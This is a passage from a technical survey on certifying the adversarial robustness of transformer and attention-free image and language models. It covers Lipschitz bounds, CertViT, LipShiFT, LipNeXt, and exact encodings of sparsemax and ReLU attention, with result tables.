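| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, as implemented by Newhouse and colleagues | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

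The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text as the others. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the weight limits but kept the rest of their architecture, training diverged. The limits therefore stabilize training in place of normalization, even where the bound is far too large for a certificate.

Even the bound of 10 gives a certified radius of only 0.0006 with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a margin of 2. That is about 140 times smaller than in the Shakespeare example. Most of the 10 comes from a final factor of 8 on the logits, but removing it would not change the radius, because the margin would shrink by the same factor.

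The comparison with LipsFormer is weak evidence about that design, because Newhouse and colleagues moved an image classifier's components to a language model and skipped each branch half the time during a short training run. They did try to make the comparison fair by training with Muon, since accuracy was only 22.7% with AdamW. Their bound of 10¹³⁰ is also miscalculated, because they set N in the formula for cosine attention to 128, the width of a head, when N is the number of tokens. For GPT-2's usual context of 1,024 tokens, the same formula would give about 10¹⁵¹. Using the smaller bound for cosine attention would reduce this figure by dozens of orders of magnitude, but it would still be too large to be useful.

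The formula for their own models has a smaller error. It divides a feed-forward branch's constant by 1.1289, but the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1, so the division is invalid. Correcting this raises the bound of 10 by about 6%. They also note that spectral normalization let the weight norms exceed the cap by around 10%, because it only estimates the largest singular value. A certificate therefore has to use accurately computed norms instead of the intended cap.

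### Where the bound of 10²⁶⁴ comes from

If every weight matrix reaches the cap of 16, a feed-forward branch has a constant of 16 × 16 = 256. Including the residual addition gives a factor of 23/24 + 256/24, or about 11.6. Twelve such factors multiply to about 10¹³, so attention must account for about 250 of the 264 orders of magnitude.

Attention contributes so much because its bound contains ‖v‖‖k‖ and ‖v‖‖q‖, which grow with the square of the token vectors' size. Without normalization layers, the proven limit on that size can rise by a factor of 4.5 at each attention layer and 10.4 at each feed-forward layer. By the last block the limit exceeds 10¹⁸, and the constant for that block's attention depends on its square. Repeating this calculation for all 12 blocks gives a total of about 10²⁷³, close to the reported figure. If attention had a constant of 256 for inputs of any size, the total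 would be about 10²⁶. This reduction is a strong argument for replacing the attention scores, although weight norms of 16 would still rule out a certificate.

By the same calculation, a cap of 1 gives a bound of 1 before the final factor on the logits, and a cap of 2 gives roughly 10⁶. Newhouse and colleagues report no 145-million-parameter model with a cap between 1 and 8, so we don't know how much accuracy a somewhat looser cap in this range would add.

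They argue that the trained model operates far from the bound's worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The proof's limit on vector size is clearly much larger than anything that occurs on ordinary text, and the true Lipschitz constant may be far below the bound.

This observation doesn't yield a certificate, because it covers only the inputs in the batch, and a perturbed input could produce larger activations. Small activations also don't imply small slopes. For example, tanh(1,000,000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope at zero is a million.

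Even a proof that the activations stay small for all inputs would not make the global bound useful at this level of accuracy, because the weight norms alone make it too large. If the RMS of every attention input were at most 160, the same formulas would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁵ for this model. If it were at most 1, as after a normalization layer, they would give about 10⁵², without counting the normalization's own constant. A certificate for such a model would need bounds on its slopes near each input, which Newhouse and colleagues did not compute.

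## Certified image classifiers with attention kept, replaced or removed

Researchers have published verified accuracies for three image classifiers that draw on transformer research. CertViT keeps attention in its L2 form. LipShiFT replaces attention with a fixed shift of features between neighboring positions. LipNeXt uses a similar shift between orthogonal matrices and has neither attention nor convolutions. All three rely on a global Lipschitz bound K and the margin rule.

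Most of the results use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.141, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change one color value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or change every value by 0.65 of a step in a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, and by 0.09 of a step in a typical ImageNet input. At this radius, the margin rule requires a logit margin of about 0.2K.

### CertViT

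*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) replaces the dot-product attention in a trained vision transformer with L2 attention, then trains the new attention for 40 to 70 epochs while keeping the other encoder layers frozen. Across 14 ImageNet models, this lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.7 points, but the models' Lipschitz bounds were still 10²⁷ or more, too large to be useful.

CertViT then shrinks the weights of each layer while keeping the layer's outputs close to what they were. For a layer with weight matrix W, it solves

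minimize Σ|Wᵢⱼ| subject to Σₜ d(Wxₜ, yₜ)² ≤ Tη for every batch of T examples,

where xₜ and yₜ are the trained layer's inputs and outputs, d measures how far W is from reproducing yₜ, and η is the tolerance. The proximal step moves every weight toward zero by a fixed amount β and sets weights smaller than β to zero. The projection step moves the matrix to the nearest one that satisfies the constraint. The Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard optimization method, combines them by repeating

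W = shrink(Z), P = project(2W − Z), Z ← Z + λ(P − W),

where Z is a working copy of the weights and λ is a step size.

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 3, which can fall to 2 before the outputs change too much. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the first round gives W = 2.9 and P = 2.8, so Z falls to 2.9. Z eventually stops at 2.1 and W at 2, the smallest value the constraint allows. The paper prints the last update with W − P instead of the standard P − W. The printed version would make this weight grow, so a new implementation should use P − W.

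The method solves a separate optimization problem for each layer, so the layers can be processed in parallel. It reduces the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, which is an upper bound on the spectral norm, rather than minimizing the norm itself. Gupta and Verma then fine-tune the whole network to recover accuracy. Neither step takes the logit margin into account.

The CIFAR-10 model was a six-layer transformer with 4.1 million parameters, trained with L2 attention from the start. CertViT lowered its bound from 8 × 10¹⁶ to 9.1 and certified 33.1% of the test images, but clean accuracy fell from 81.4% to 75.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a 12-layer model reached 36.3% clean accuracy but only 2.3% verified accuracy. Of the 14 ImageNet models, only the two smallest had any certified images. The next-lowest bound was 72.9, so an image would need a margin of almost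 15 to be certified.

These certificates may not account for layer normalization. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound linear maps, GELU and L2 attention, but they give no constant for layer normalization, although the standard implementation they built on normalizes twice in each block. Each normalization can multiply the bound by several hundred, so a bound near 10 is not valid for these models unless the code removes or replaces the normalization. Anyone relying on the certificates should check whether it does.

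### LipShiFT and the channel shift

*LipShift* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) drops L2 attention because the bound for L2 attention grows with the number of tokens. It builds on ShiftViT, a 2022 vision transformer that moves information between positions by shifting channels, the components of the vector at each position. Different channels move one position left, right, up or down, and the rest stay in place.

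In a row of positions with three channels each, position i holds (aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ). If the first channel shifts right and the second shifts left, position 2 holds (a₁, b₃, c₂). The next layer can combine these three numbers, so its output at position 2 can depend on both neighbors.

The shift has no parameters. If values that leave at one edge return at the other, the shift only reorders numbers, which preserves all distances. If zeros fill the gap instead, distances never increase. The shift's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 in both cases, for any number of positions. Because the shift is a fixed linear map, bound propagation would also need no relaxation for it. However, the shift moves information in the same pattern for every image, and 28 shifts move it at most 28 positions, whereas attention can select positions according to the image and read from any of them in a single layer.

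Menon and colleagues also replaced most of the rest of ShiftViT.

| Part of ShiftViT | Replacement in LipShiFT | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalization, which divides by a standard deviation | CenterNorm | The division has a very large slope when the variance is small |
| GELU | MinMax, which sorts channels in pairs | Constant of 1 instead of about 1.13, and gradients keep their size |
| Feed-forward layer | Linear residual convolution | Tighter bound |
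| Adaptive average pooling | Ordinary average pooling | The bound on pooling depends on the input size |
| Linear output layer | Output layer with normalized weights | Better certificates when there are many classes |
| Standard initialization | Matrices divided by their largest singular value | Every linear layer starts with a constant of 1 |

The linear residual convolution avoids the usual rule for residual additions, which adds 1 to the branch's Lipschitz constant. When the branch is a linear map W, x + Wx is the single linear map I + W, whose spectral norm a program can compute directly. For example, if W halves every vector and reverses its sign, the usual rule gives 1.5, but the true constant is 0.5.

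LipShiFT's training uses EMMA, a loss function from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which also introduced the convolutional classifier LiResNet. EMMA uses the current Lipschitz bound to widen the margin against all competing classes at once. The target radius rises from zero to 36/255 over the first two-thirds of the epochs.

On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT's reported bound is 192, about 20 times CertViT's, so it needs a margin of about 38 to certify an image, compared with 1.8 for CertViT. LipShiFT still certifies 63.2% of the images, nearly twice CertViT's share, because its training also enlarges the margins.

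LipShiFT's proofs are also nearly tight. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, left the model with 65.0% accuracy, so a better verifier could raise its verified accuracy by at most 1.8 points. However, the reported bounds include a correction for dropout that may make them too small, in which case the verified accuracies are too high.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, wanted a certified model that keeps improving as it grows. Each block computes

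Y = Rᵀ S(R(X + p)), Z = σ(MY + b),

where X holds the features at all positions, p is a learned position embedding, S is the channel shift, b is a bias, and R and M are orthogonal matrices. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. R mixes the channels before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so each block can shift a different combination of features.

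Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves distances, and none of the other steps increases them. The block has no residual addition, so the bound for the whole network is 1 at any depth. Certification at 36/255 therefore requires a margin of only 0.2.

Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution that acts on one channel and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Averaging neighboring pixels, for example, turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros, so two images that differ by this pattern become identical. Shrinking distances in this way reduces the margins without lowering the proven bound.

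In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the shift lowered verified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, because positions could no longer exchange information before the final pooling. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%. Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best, perhaps because the unshifted channels preserve where each feature was.

The main obstacle to larger models was the cost of keeping matrices orthogonal. Many earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters during every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and updates it by

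X ← X · exp(A), with Aᵀ = −A,

where X now stands for the matrix and A comes from the gradient. The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and the updated matrix is too.

Large models train with small steps, so a few terms of the exponential's series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2. This threshold allows rotations of up to about 0.035 radians, where the shortened series stretches a vector by about two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, and a certificate with K = 1 depends on correcting them, so the optimizer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

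Each update requires at most five extra matrix multiplications, and training works with 16-bit numbers. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one ImageNet epoch took 8.9 minutes for a model with a billion parameters. BRONet, a 2025 convolutional model with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes because it computes its convolutions through Fourier transforms with complex numbers.

Widening the models helped more than deepening them. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius, widening a 32-layer model from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised verified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel model from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On the CIFAR datasets, increasing model size beyond a certain point raised clean accuracy but lowered verified accuracy, a form of overfitting. Hu and colleagues countered this by adding training images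 generated by a diffusion model.

### Verified accuracy at radius 36/255

The next table adds two convolutional models for comparison. The first, CHORD LiResNet from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), extends LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers. Gupta and Verma applied the CertViT procedure to the second, a small plain convolutional network.

| Dataset | Model | Mixing between positions | Parameters | Generated training data | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy |
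|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CertViT | L2 attention | 4.1M | No | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CertViT procedure, small network | Convolution | 2.5M | No | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | Shift | 49M | No | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | Shift | 49M | Yes | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | Convolution | 83M | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Shift | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
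| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | Shift | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CertViT | L2 attention | 9.1M | No | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CertViT procedure, small network | Convolution | 5.3M | No | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipShiFT | Shift | 49M | No | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | Convolution | 83M | Yes | 48.4% | 37.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | Shift | 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% |
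| ImageNet | CertViT, smallest ViT | L2 attention | 5.2M | No | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | Convolution | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | Shift | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Menon and colleagues list the same accuracies for CertViT as Gupta and Verma's paper, but their parameter counts for it are ten times too high. They list 91 million parameters for CertViT's Tiny ImageNet model and describe LipShiFT as nearly half its size, when LipShiFT is more than five times as large. They also list 49 million parameters for CHORD LiResNet, while the table uses Hu and colleagues' figure of 83 million.

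The best verified accuracy on each dataset comes from a model without attention, but the models also differ in training data, size and loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Generated images alone raised LiResNet's verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.9% to 70.1%. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), generated images improved four architectures by as much as 5.28 points. The gain was 6 points for a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters. Extra training data can also make up for a smaller model. LipNeXt, trained without generated images, beats BRONet on ImageNet by only half a point despite having 23 times as many parameters.

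Even two models that mix positions by shifting can differ widely in certified accuracy. LipShiFT and the smallest LipNeXt are similar in size and both use EMMA, but without generated data, LipNeXt scores 8 points higher on CIFAR-10.

Gupta and Verma's experiments are the fairest test of attention because they applied the same procedure to both convolutional networks and transformers. On Tiny ImageNet, the two models have similar clean accuracy, but the procedure certifies 26.3% of images for the convolutional network and 2.3% for the transformer. The transformer is also deeper and has residual additions, so attention may not account for the whole difference. Gupta and Verma also tried earlier methods for Lipschitz-bounded training on vision transformers and could not certify any images. This suggests that adding a margin loss to an ordinary transformer isn't enough to make it certifiable.

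The CertViT paper's claim to have beaten those earlier methods on convolutional networks is weaker. The paper reports 49.3% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from its own run of GloRo, one of those methods, but Menon and colleagues list 60.0% for GloRo on the same type of network. That is higher than CertViT's 57.3% on that network.

Loose proofs explain only part of CertViT's low scores. An attack reduced the CIFAR-10 transformer to 42.7% accuracy and the Tiny ImageNet one to 13.1%. These models' verified accuracy cannot exceed those figures, and LipShiFT's is already higher on both datasets. To match LipShiFT, CertViT's models would need different training as well as tighter bounds.

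The ImageNet result is more favorable to attention. CertViT's smallest transformer matches LipNeXt's clean accuracy with almost 400 times fewer parameters. Its verified accuracy is about half of LipNeXt's, and even that figure depends on the unresolved question about normalization. Still, this gives some reason to try a small transformer with L2 attention, weak residual branches, a margin loss and generated data, a combination that none of the papers compared here tested.

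### Newer certified models that keep attention

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) excluded attention-based architectures because standard attention is not Lipschitz.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes attention layers that work like steps of gradient descent. With a small enough step, such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the permitted step depends on the layer's range of possible inputs, so it differs between layers. The constant of 1 covers only changes to one token while the distribution of all tokens stays fixed. Changes to that distribution have a separate constant, which can be larger. Perturbing an image changes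 both the individual tokens and their distribution, so a certificate would need both constants.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, keep ordinary dot-product attention and obtain certificates by adding random noise. They add it right after the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns image patches into tokens, and hold that layer's spectral norm at 1. A small change to the image then moves the tokens only slightly compared with the noise. Whatever attention does afterwards, the average score E of each class (between 0 and 1) satisfies

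E(x′) ≤ e^ε · E(x) + δ

for any two images x and x′ within the chosen radius, where ε and δ depend on the amount of noise. With their setting of ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the prediction cannot change if the top class has an average score above about 0.90 and the scores sum to one.

The certificate depends on where the noise is added. When Yan and colleagues added it after the first attention block instead, accuracy stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they used, because training cancelled the noise's effect. That model had no certificate, since there is no bound on how much attention's output can change.

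A program can only estimate the average scores by running the model many times, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The same is true of randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier by adding noise to the image itself and taking a majority vote. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing gives tighter Euclidean certificates than their method. Hu and colleagues say it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing is the more practical choice for someone who must keep standard attention and can accept the extra runs and a small chance of error.

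### Whether a model without attention is a transformer

Menon and colleagues call LipShiFT a transformer and list it with the vision transformers in their comparison. The case for calling it a transformer is that transformers alternate between mixing information across positions and processing each position separately, and attention is one way to do the mixing. Hu and colleagues cite MetaFormer, a 2022 study in which much simpler mixing operations also worked well. ShiftViT keeps the layout of a vision transformer and changes only the mixing step.

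The argument against counting these models as transformers is that the input determines which positions exchange information in attention but not in a shift. Brau and colleagues describe LipNeXt's shift as emulating a convolution, and Hu and colleagues themselves treat it in their theorem as a convolution with a one-entry kernel. LipShiFT also drops the feed-forward layers and the original normalization, so little of a transformer block remains.

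When judging evidence about verification, it is more useful not to count LipShiFT and LipNeXt as transformers, because they leave out the input-dependent weights that make transformers hard to verify. For someone building a new image classifier, the label doesn't matter, and LipNeXt or a convolutional model is the better choice. Neither result helps someone who has to certify a language model or an existing vision transformer, because removing attention would mean training a different model.

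## Replacing softmax with sparsemax, ReLU or linear attention

A designer who has to keep attention can still replace softmax. Verifiers have to relax both its exponential and its division. Softmax divides by a sum over all positions, so a change in one score changes every weight in the row. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which keeps softmax and tightens its bounds, gives this coupling as the reason transformers are harder to certify than feed-forward networks.

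Sparsemax removes the exponential. ReLU attention also removes the coupling and the division by a varying sum. Linear attention, in its simplest form, uses the scores as weights. All three still multiply queries by keys and weights by values.

Ataei (2026) proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the query-key product makes exact certification hard. The theorem concerns one softmax head with constant values and two tokens, one of which supplies the query. Each component of the tokens varies within an interval. Even in this small case, deciding whether the output can reach a given level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case, even with the softmax.

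Ataei's hardness proof encodes a difficult graph problem in the score between the two tokens and relies only on softmax increasing with that score. The three replacements also increase with the score over part of their range, so the same construction should work for them, but the proof covers only softmax. Replacing softmax therefore probably can't make exact certification easy, though it can tighten relaxations or make an exact encoding possible.

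### How sparsemax works

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define sparsemax as the list of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores s₁, …, sₙ in Euclidean distance. They show that the weight for the score sᵢ is

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ is the only number that makes the weights sum to one. To find τ, sort the scores from largest to smallest and write s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th largest. Then find the largest k for which

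1 + k·s₍ₖ₎ > s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎.

The threshold is τ = (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎ − 1)/k.

For the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5), the condition holds for k = 1, since 2.0 > 1.0, and for k = 2, since 2.2 > 1.6. It fails for k = 3, because −0.5 is less than 1.1. The threshold is therefore (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0). Softmax gives (0.53, 0.35, 0.12) for the same scores.

Each sparsemax weight is a linear function of the scores as long as the same tokens have nonzero weight. Any nonempty set of tokens can have nonzero weight, so sparsemax over ten scores has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 linear pieces. If one score exceeds all the others by at least 1, its token's weight stays at exactly 1, whereas softmax weights never become constant in this way. If a verifier proves that one score keeps this lead throughout the perturbation region, the weights are fixed there and the attention output is that token's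 value.

Sparsemax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, twice that of softmax. It maps its input to the closest point of a convex set, which never increases the distance between two inputs but can preserve it. Replacing softmax with sparsemax therefore does not help with a global Lipschitz certificate.

### Encoding sparsemax exactly

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, wrote the sparsemax algorithm as constraints in a mixed-integer quadratic program. For the sorting step, they introduce a matrix P of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column, and require

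ŝ = Ps, with ŝ₁ ≥ ŝ₂ ≥ … ≥ ŝₙ.

The next step needs switches that record which sorted positions satisfy the condition on k. With ρₖ = 1 + kŝₖ − (ŝ₁ + … + ŝₖ), the switch ζₖ must be 1 if ρₖ is positive and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

ρₖ ≤ M⁺ζₖ and η − ρₖ ≤ M⁻(1 − ζₖ),

where η is 0.000001 and M⁺ and M⁻ are constants large enough to switch a constraint off. In the example, ρ is (1, 0.6, −1.6), so ζ is (1, 1, 0). The number of ones is k, and a quadratic constraint expresses the division by k in the formula for τ.

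Smaller constants tighten the solver's intermediate relaxations. Liao and colleagues prove that M⁺ = 1 always suffices, because ρ₁ is 1 and later values of ρ are never larger. For M⁻, they use bounds on the scores. If all the scores lie between l and h, then ρₖ is at least 1 − (k − 1)(h − l). When this bound is positive, position k always has nonzero weight, and the program can omit the second constraint.

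The constant η creates a small gap in the encoding, because no setting of the switch allows a ρₖ between 0 and η. The solver would miss any adversarial example in that gap. Setting η to zero fixes this without creating any ambiguity, because when ρₖ is exactly zero, the token at position k gets zero weight and τ is the same whether or not the algorithm counts that token.

The encoding could also be much smaller. Since only one τ makes the weights sum to one, a program can leave τ as an unknown and impose

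pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0) for every i, and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

This form needs only one switch per score and no sorting or division. The largest weight lies between 1/n and 1, so τ lies between the largest score minus 1 and the largest score minus 1/n, which gives the bounds for the switches. A row of ten scores needs 10 switches instead of 110. The model that Liao and colleagues verified has two heads with ten rows each, so sorting and counting would take about 2,200 switches, and their whole program has about 2,500. They did not try the shorter form, so its effect on solving time is unknown.

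They also give a rule for bounding each weight from intervals for the scores. A weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower bound and all the others are at their upper bounds, and largest in the opposite case. The rule also works for softmax. In their model, it usually narrowed a weight's range to a width of about 0.1.

### The lane-departure experiment

Liao and colleagues tested the encoding on a driver-assistance task. The model receives ten time steps covering one second of highway driving. Each step is a token with 14 features, such as the car's distance from the lane center, its velocity and the time to collision with surrounding vehicles. The model predicts whether the car will leave its lane within the next second and, if so, on which side and when. The data come from drone recordings of German highways.

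The transformers have one or two layers, two heads of width 4 and feed-forward layers of width 8. For comparison, the researchers replaced the attention in each block with a feed-forward network of width 16, which has a similar number of parameters. The next table shows the models with mean-only normalization, the kind the researchers verified. A timing prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.1 seconds.

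| Network | Direction, 1 layer | Timing, 1 layer | Direction, 2 layers | Timing, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, sparsemax | 98.3% | 88.5% | 98.5% | 91.4% |
| Transformer, softmax | 98.0% | 87.6% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Feed-forward, ReLU | 97.5% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 85.0% |

Sparsemax loses essentially no accuracy here. With standard normalization or none, its direction accuracy also stays within 0.2 points of softmax's. The researchers report the best results of each training run but not how much results vary between runs, so small differences in either direction mean little.

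They then used Gurobi, a commercial solver, to look for the nearest adversarial example to each of five inputs, up to a distance of 0.05 in normalized features. To speed up the search, they divided the region into shells and moved outward only after ruling out adversarial examples in the inner ones.

| Method | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 2,367 s | 3,603 s |
| Interval bounds without the sparsemax rule | 1,704 s | 3,605 s |
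| Interval bounds with the sparsemax rule | 950 s | 2,937 s |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s |
| Shells of width 0.01 | 794 s | 1,557 s |
| Sparsemax rule and shells of width 0.005 | 297 s | 1,413 s |
| Sparsemax rule and shells of width 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s |

The best combination is about ten times as fast as the plain encoding. The true ratio may be larger, because runs in the first two rows stopped after about an hour without finishing. The sparsemax rule helped with one shell width but not the other, and five inputs are too few to choose a width.

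These times are for a one-layer model with about 1,600 neurons, where the perturbation can change only the last time step. This restriction removes most of the difficult products, those of two varying vectors. The other nine tokens keep their queries, keys and values, so in nine of the ten rows only one score varies, and it is linear in the perturbation. Only one difficult product remains per head, the last token's score for itself. Perturbing every time step or adding a second layer would make most of the scores quadratic, so these times are little evidence of how the method would scale.

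For the robustness comparison, Liao and colleagues measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes. They first compared one transformer with one feed-forward network on 60 inputs that both classified correctly. The transformer was more robust on 26 inputs, less robust on 32 and equally robust on 2. This split could easily arise by chance.

The second comparison gave a clearer result. They trained five feed-forward networks and five transformers and checked each on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01. The feed-forward networks passed all 100 checks and the transformers passed 69. In the other 31 cases, the nearest adversarial example was 0.0041 away on average. The transformers therefore tended to be less robust than feed-forward networks of similar size, though generally more accurate.

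The encoding is exact, so loose proofs can't explain this difference. The cause could be attention in general or the steepness of sparsemax in particular, and the experiment can't separate the two because no exact encoding exists for the softmax models. It covers five networks of each kind and one dataset, so it also doesn't support a general ranking of architectures.

### Accuracy of sparsemax in larger models

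*Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports that replacing softmax with sparsemax in a GPT-2-sized language model raised the loss on OpenWebText from 3.134 to 3.197, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 6%. Also replacing GELU with the piecewise-linear LeakyReLU had almost no further effect. Removing the variance division from the resulting model raised the loss by 0.009, a smaller increase than sparsemax caused.

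Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *AdaSplash*, obtained better results with text encoders. They continued training RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two pretrained models, on two billion tokens, either with softmax or with a gradual transition to a sparser function. One of these functions was sparsemax. Another was 1.5-entmax, which lies between softmax and sparsemax and computes

pᵢ = max(sᵢ/2 − τ, 0)²,

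where τ again makes the weights sum to one. The next table averages their scores on four document-retrieval tasks. The measure ranges from 0 to 100 and rewards a model for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Model | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 40.7 | 43.4 | 41.8 |
| ModernBERT | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 |

Sparsemax beats softmax in seven of the eight comparisons, but for RoBERTa a single task accounts for the whole average gain. These results show that a designer can convert an existing softmax encoder to sparsemax without retraining it from scratch.

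For language models, 1.5-entmax may be the better choice. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch, and its validation loss was 3.263 with 1.5-entmax and 3.283 with softmax. Each training step took 1.03 seconds with 1.5-entmax and 0.98 seconds with softmax. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) reports that 1.5-entmax models with 350 million and one billion parameters matched or exceeded softmax in accuracy on downstream tasks, but had clearly worse perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

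Because of the square, 1.5-entmax is not piecewise linear. It can still be encoded exactly in a quadratic program, with one switch and one quadratic equation per score. Attention needs quadratic constraints anyway. Neither AdaSplash paper is about verification, so it is still unknown how much these extra equations would slow verification in practice.

### ReLU attention

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides by the number of tokens L instead of by a sum that depends on the input. The output for token i is

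oᵢ = (1/L) Σⱼ max(0, qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) vⱼ,

where d is the width of the head. Since L is a constant, the division is linear. Each weight depends on one score only. If that score is positive throughout the perturbation region, the weight is an exact linear function of it, and if the score is always negative, the weight is zero. Only scores whose sign is undecided need a relaxation or, in an exact encoding, a switch.

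The next table compares the three functions on the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5) when each score can move independently by 0.1. Each interval is exact for its weight taken alone.

| Score | Softmax weight | Sparsemax weight | ReLU weight, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.478 to 0.578 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.300 to 0.367 |
| 0.6 | 0.310 to 0.401 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.233 |
| −0.5 | 0.099 to 0.140 | 0 | 0 |

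The ReLU intervals are the narrowest, but mostly because the ReLU weights are smaller. Before the perturbation, they sum to 0.53, while the softmax and sparsemax weights each sum to 1. The three widths add up to 25% of the total weight for ReLU, 23% for softmax and 40% for sparsemax, so the ReLU intervals are proportionally no tighter than the softmax ones. For small perturbations, the advantage of ReLU is that its weights are simple functions of the scores, which lets a verifier track how they depend on the input.

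For large perturbations, ReLU attention has wider intervals than softmax attention because its weights have no upper limit, while softmax weights can't exceed 1. If each score can change by up to 3, the first softmax weight ranges from 0.003 to 0.998, and the first ReLU weight ranges from 0 to 1.33.

The ReLU weights also no longer sum to one, so a verifier can't use that fact to tighten its bounds. Suppose one component of the value vectors equals 10 for all three tokens. Softmax attention then outputs exactly 10, whatever the scores are. A verifier that treats the weights in the table as independent can prove only that the output lies between 8.9 and 11.2, but one that uses the sum finds the exact answer. With ReLU attention, the output actually varies from 4.7 to 6.0, so no verifier can prove a narrower range. More generally, each component of a softmax or sparsemax output lies between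 the smallest and largest values of that component across the tokens, which ReLU attention doesn't guarantee.

The evidence on accuracy comes from image classification. In *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small to large vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. With equal compute, ReLU attention approached or matched the accuracy of softmax. Earlier attempts had lost accuracy, and the researchers found that dividing by the sequence length L was important for avoiding this. Among the powers of L they tried, exponents close to 1 usually worked best. Squared ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and other functions did about as well as ReLU with that scaling, so they chose ReLU for its speed.

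"Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers" gives a short argument for why dividing by the sequence length L helps. Softmax weights average 1/L because they sum to one. At the start of training, the typical size of the scores does not depend on L, so dividing their ReLU by L gives weights of a similar average size. The rest of the network can then keep its usual training settings.

Wortsman and colleagues apply layer normalization to queries and keys before the dot product, which brings back the variance division that bound propagation handles badly. They included the normalization because larger models had been unstable without it. Removing it made little difference in their small models, so a designer of a small certified model can probably leave it out.

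### Linear attention

The simplest form of linear attention uses the scores directly as weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qᵢ.

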